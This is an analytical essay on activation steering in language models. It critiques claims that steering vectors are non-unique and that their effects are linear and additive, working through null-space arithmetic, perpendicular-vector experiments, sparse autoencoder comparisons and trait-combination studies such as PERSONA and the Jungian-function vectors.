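Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that for any steering vector, there are infinitely many others that point in different directions and change the model's outputs in the same way. If they are right, a successful steering experiment can't show that a model represents honesty, for example, as one particular direction.

### Vectors that later layers ignore

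The argument uses the approximation that adding v at strength α changes the logits by αJv, where the Jacobian J lists how quickly each token's logit changes with each number in the activation. J turns some vectors into no change at all, and these vectors make up its null space. If v₀ is one of them, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v + v₀ has the same effect as v.

Suppose activations have three numbers and there are two tokens, C and D, whose rows in J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector (2, 0, 0) raises C's logit by 2 and leaves D's unchanged. The null space of J consists of (1, 1, −1) and its multiples. Subtracting four times that vector from (2, 0, 0) gives (−2, −4, 4), which has the same effect on both logits. Yet the cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is −0.33, so they point partly in opposite directions.

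This example must have a null space because two rows can't cover three dimensions. A real model has many more tokens than numbers in an activation, so the same reasoning doesn't guarantee it a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on evidence that many directions barely affect the outputs of large models. But a weak effect grows with the length of the added vector, so a long enough v₀ would change the outputs.

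The bigger gap is that J changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath count two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on every prompt, but in their proof they treat J's null space as the same for all prompts. Suppose C's row is (1, 1) on one prompt and (1, −1) on another. Adding (1, −1) does nothing on the first prompt and raises C's logit by 2 on the second. Only (0, 0) leaves C's logit unchanged on both.

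Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by recording activations on 200 prompts and counting the directions along which the activations varied noticeably. They found about 60 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. They describe the rest of the space as inert, but pushing along a direction where activations rarely vary could still have a large effect. If each prompt supplied one activation, the count also couldn't have exceeded 200, so at least 95% of the dimensions would have looked inert in any model with 4,096 of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the inert directions match the null space of J.

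### Tests with perpendicular vectors

Their experiments tested the claim more directly on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, added it at the middle layer of the same two models, and scored the resulting text with separate classifiers. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v and compared the scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

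With ten random vectors for each trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. However, the random vectors had length 1, and the description of the experiment doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, the original and altered vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.995, and similar scores would be expected. If v had length 1, the similarity would be 0.71 and the result would be much more informative.

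Another test compared v with the first principal component of the activations. Cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d never exceeded 0.26. In the most striking case, sentiment in Llama, the similarity was −0.54 and d was 0.19. (A principal component has no natural sign, so the researchers could as easily have flipped it and obtained 0.54.)

Two vectors can also have similar scores because neither steers well. If the classifier gives a sentiment score of 0.50 without steering, 0.52 with one vector and 0.51 with the other, the vectors look equivalent although they hardly affect sentiment. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their vectors reliably shifted behavior in the intended direction, and the strengths they tested include 0. But all the values of d above compare one steered output with another, so they don't measure how much either vector changed the trait.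 Im and Li's results add to the doubt about whether both vectors steered well, because principal components steered less well than the difference of means in most of their tests. If one vector had worked well here and the other badly, d should have been large.

The equivalence also didn't hold for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to estimate the vectors, where adding a perpendicular vector gave values of d around 0.7. The researchers attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores for those traits. But calculating d involves dividing by the spread of the scores, so more variance should normally make d smaller.

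The clearest evidence comes from a test that measured the logits themselves and gave the perpendicular vector the same length as v. The table shows how far the logits moved when the researchers added v, and how much further they moved when the researchers added the perpendicular vector as well:

| Trait | Qwen: v | Qwen: perpendicular vector | Llama: v | Llama: perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
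| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

The perpendicular vectors moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all, so the perpendicular vectors were far from the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v both removes v and adds another vector. For formality in Llama, removing v moves the logits by 119 and adding a perpendicular vector moves them by 64. If the two changes are unrelated, the combined distance should be √(119² + 64²), or 135, and the measured distance was 137. Adding the perpendicular vector would therefore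 have changed the logits less than replacing v even if later layers treated it like any other vector.

### How much non-uniqueness remains

The logits can change a lot without changing a trait, because most of the change may be in the logits of tokens that were unlikely to appear anyway. The weaker claim that many vectors have the same effect on one trait is therefore still plausible.

For small pushes, a test that measures one number per prompt can't single out one steering vector if it has fewer prompts than the activations have dimensions. The number might be the logit of the sycophantic answer minus the logit of the frank one. Each prompt rules out changes to the vector along only one direction, so with 100 prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations, a researcher could alter the vector along at least 3,996 dimensions without affecting any of the results. This holds even if the Jacobian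 differs between prompts. But the altered vector might behave differently on a new prompt, so the two vectors aren't necessarily equivalent in general.

Braun and colleagues found that none of the vectors from seven kinds of prompt clearly worked best, but the vectors often worked on different questions, so they were not interchangeable.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can have a direction without having a unique one perpendicular to all others, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out.

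In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors match the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. Some of the autoencoder's features correspond to recognisable concepts. If a steering vector for the Golden Gate Bridge encodes that concept, the bridge feature should be prominent when the autoencoder decomposes the vector. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

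This failure is surprisingly complete, but it doesn't show which of the two directions is wrong. The autoencoder's features are themselves estimates, and a model may have several features for one concept. An autoencoder also learns from whole activations, so it may handle a difference between two activations poorly. Still, the result gives us no reason to expect a vector to match the autoencoder's feature just because it steers successfully.

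### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt challenges a different assumption, that a direction has one meaning, by deliberately training vectors that violate it. Adding more of one of these vectors doesn't strengthen its original effect, and adding two of them together doesn't combine their effects. If the assumption held, adding more of a sadness vector would make the text sadder, and adding it to a formality vector would make the text both sad and formal.

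In one experiment, gradient descent found a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model toward one task alone, adding α₂v steers it toward another, and so on. One of the tasks is to write a response that another language model judges negative in sentiment. In a second experiment, v₁ steers toward one task and v₂ toward another, while v₁ + v₂ steers toward an unrelated third task.

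The training objective combined a likelihood term with a KL penalty. The likelihood term rewards a vector for making example responses more probable, as in the direct training method described earlier. The KL penalty discourages the steered model's predictions from moving too far from a reference, usually the original model's predictions. This should make the vectors less likely to succeed by simply disrupting the model, but it doesn't require them to resemble anything the model computes by itself.

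Hewitt concludes that the model processes these directions in a highly nonlinear way. That is one possibility. For example, one neuron could switch on a behavior above a certain strength, and another could cancel it above a higher strength. But competition between outputs could give a similar result even if every logit changed in proportion to strength. Suppose a model chooses between an ordinary response and three tasks, whose scores rise by 5, 10 and 15 for each unit of strength (the numbers are invented):

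| Strength | Ordinary | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −20 | −45 | Ordinary |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −15 | Task 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 15 | Task 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 45 | Task 3 |

After softmax, the most likely response has at least 98% of the probability in every row. The vector here is a combination of three ordinary directions, and changing its strength changes which of them determines the most likely response.

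Similarly, adding two vectors can give the highest score to a task that neither vector puts first alone, even when their effects on the scores add exactly. Suppose that all three tasks start with equal scores. One vector adds 20 to task 1 and 15 to task 3, while the other adds 20 to task 2 and 15 to task 3. Used alone, the first vector puts task 1 first and the second puts task 2 first. Their sum adds 20, 20 and 30, so task 3 scores highest.

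This explanation requires the tasks to compete, perhaps over the first few words of the response. It works less well for tasks that can occur together, such as expressing negative sentiment and following an unrelated instruction. Measuring the log-probability of typical responses to each task at many strengths would help distinguish the two explanations. If the tasks compete, the differences between these log-probabilities should change linearly with strength, whereas a neuron that switches on partway would change the slope.

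On either explanation, researchers can't infer a vector's effect at one strength from its effect at another. For example, a safety team that tests an honesty vector at strength 1 can't assume that strength 3 will make the model more honest.

Hewitt's examples are weaker evidence against the claim that every feature has a direction, which doesn't imply that every direction is a feature. For example, adding a vector for owls to a vector for Tuesday could produce a direction that corresponds to no concept in the model. Hewitt's wording of the hypothesis, that directions in activation space correspond to high-level features, is closer to the claim that every direction is a feature. Hewitt also accepts that the experiments don't rule out some directions being truly linear, so they contradict the strong form of the hypothesis more than the weak one.

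### Are trained vectors unnatural?

One reply is that gradient descent can find vectors that push activations to values they never take on ordinary text. A difference of means is computed from the model's own activations, so it may be a better guide to how the model works. Hewitt discusses a 2026 essay in which David Africa appeals partly to a sense of naturalness to explain why such vectors should work.

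Hewitt sees some merit in this intuition but doesn't accept the distinction. An average of activations is also an odd object, and nobody has established what counts as a basic feature. Hewitt also argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, preserve text quality better, and have fewer side effects on other behaviors. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters should therefore define it formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist.

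If the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where none of those activations are. Adding a difference of means is guaranteed to move the average negative activation onto the average positive one only at strength 1. At strength 4, it moves the activation well past that point.

The argument from performance is weaker. A vector can be effective because it exploits something the model never does by itself, so better steering isn't evidence of a better description. The performance gap also depends on the training method. In AxBench, one kind of trained vector steered best and another came last.

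We could call a vector natural at a given strength if adding it produces activations that the model also reaches on ordinary text. Researchers could check whether Hewitt's vectors meet this standard at all four strengths. If the vectors do, the objection fails; otherwise, researchers should apply the same check to every difference of means they add at high strength.

So far, Hewitt's experiments show that vectors with these properties exist and that gradient descent can find them, but not how often difference-of-means vectors have the same properties. To find out, a researcher could estimate a few dozen difference-of-means vectors, add each at many strengths and in many pairs, and record a wide range of behaviors each time.

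Some evidence suggests that ordinary vectors have more predictable effects over a limited range of strengths. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that behavior changed almost linearly for strengths between −1 and 1, then levelled off. The results closely fit a simple model in which each unit of strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the behavior. For example, if the probability starts at 50% and each unit adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability rises to 88% at strength 1 and 98% at strength 2. The curve flattens because probabilities can't exceed 100%, even though each unit still adds the same amount to the log-odds. The pattern held across prompts with different numbers of worked examples. But an experiment that tracks only one behavior could miss another that appears at higher strengths.

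The objection about naturalness is weaker for tendencies that fine-tuning installs, because fine-tuning itself uses gradient descent. In the subliminal learning experiments, student models acquired vectors through fine-tuning, including random ones with no recognisable meaning. The training did not require such a vector to have the same effect at every strength, so a developer who finds one should test it at several strengths.

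### Combining traits

Developers often want an assistant to combine traits, such as being both warm and frank. The simplest method is to add the traits' vectors, as *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does with personality traits. It estimates a vector for each trait from contrasting examples and reports that the vectors are approximately perpendicular. It also multiplies a vector to strengthen a trait, subtracts a vector to suppress one, and can change the mixture during a conversation to suit the context.

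*PERSONA* scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning. On a new test of adapting personality to changing situations, it won up to 91% of comparisons. These results show that the whole system works well, but they don't directly test whether the vectors add up. A direct test would compare how much each trait changes when its vector is applied alone and when the other vector is also applied.

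For small pushes, the effects of two vectors on the logits add whatever the angle between them, because J(v₁ + v₂) = Jv₁ + Jv₂. The angle does change the size of the total push. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 1.41, while two with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have a sum of length 1.73. Overlapping vectors both push along the direction they share, which can take the model beyond the range where the linear approximation holds. Perpendicular vectors can also interfere. For example, a vector for warmth may affect frankness even if it is perpendicular to the vector for frankness.

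The number of dimensions also limits how many concepts can have mutually perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. At least two of their directions can't be perpendicular, so moving an activation along one also moves it along the other. A model with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it probably represents many more concepts than that.

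Studies of trait vectors disagree about how much the angle between vectors matters. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, cite Kang and colleagues' finding that adding vectors works when they are approximately perpendicular. They also cite Bhandari and colleagues, who found that vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits overlap and that geometric independence doesn't guarantee independent effects on behavior. Raj's measurements support this last finding, since the angle between two vectors hardly predicted how strongly one affected the other's behavior.

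Length can also explain why a combination fails. In one experiment, 20 perpendicular vectors each steered a model toward writing code, but their average did not. A reply to *The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors* noted that averaging n perpendicular vectors divides their length by √n. The average of 20 vectors of length 20 would therefore have a length of about 4.5, and the individual vectors had already stopped working at a length of 7.

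Zai and colleagues estimated a vector for a combination of two traits directly, rather than adding the two traits' vectors, and then examined how much of it the separate vectors could explain. Their traits were Carl Jung's eight "cognitive functions", such as a concern for logical consistency and a taste for exploring possibilities. Jung's theory is controversial in psychology, and they used it only as labels.

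The researchers had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, including Jay Gatsby and Aladdin. Smaller models then filled in a questionnaire as each character, which gave the character a score for each trait. To estimate a trait's vector, the researchers had the model answer five open questions as each of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. For a pair of traits, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and repeated the procedure.

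They scaled each joint vector u₁₂ to length 1 and found the best approximation to it from the two separate vectors:

u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The remainder r is what no weighted sum of the two can reproduce. Its length would be 0 if the joint vector were an exact combination, and close to 1 for a random vector. These are the averages over twelve pairs of traits:

| Vectors used for the approximation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
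|---|---|---|---|
| The two matching traits | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Two unrelated traits | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

A remainder of 0.38 means that the approximation has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the joint vector. The squared lengths of the approximation and the remainder add up to 1, so the similarity is √(1 − 0.38²). Even the unrelated traits reach a cosine similarity of about 0.64 in Llama, because all the trait vectors share a common component.

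Gemma's small remainders are weaker evidence that directions add up than they seem. Unrelated traits also fit well in Gemma, and for half of the pairs, one of the two weights was at most 0.15, so the joint vector was nearly a copy of one trait's vector. Remainders also varied between pairs, ranging from 0.24 to 0.65 in Llama.

Part of the resemblance probably comes from the method. A character with a very high total score probably scores high on at least one of the two traits, so some of the same characters may have shaped both the joint vector and the separate ones. But with only ten characters in each group, chance alone would produce some remainder. Estimating the joint vector twice, from different characters, would show how much remainder to expect from chance.

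A vector's angle to the joint vector also doesn't establish how the vector affects the model. In Llama, the joint vector for logical consistency and exploring possibilities changed both questionnaire scores, but Zai and colleagues did not test whether the weighted sum of the separate vectors would do the same. The missing 14% of squared length could be noise or what makes the two traits work together.

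Steering also lowered scores much more than it raised them. On a scale from 0 to 100, no trait rose by more than 10.8 points, while the largest fall was about 45 points. The models already rated themselves highly on most traits, which left little room for an increase. This makes it hard to test whether two vectors can strengthen two traits at once.

The scores also measure only what a steered model reports about itself, which can change without a matching change in behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector for choices with one for self-reports and measured both outputs, which usually changed together. This is good evidence that two vectors can keep their separate effects when added, although the model never had to show both tendencies in a single response.
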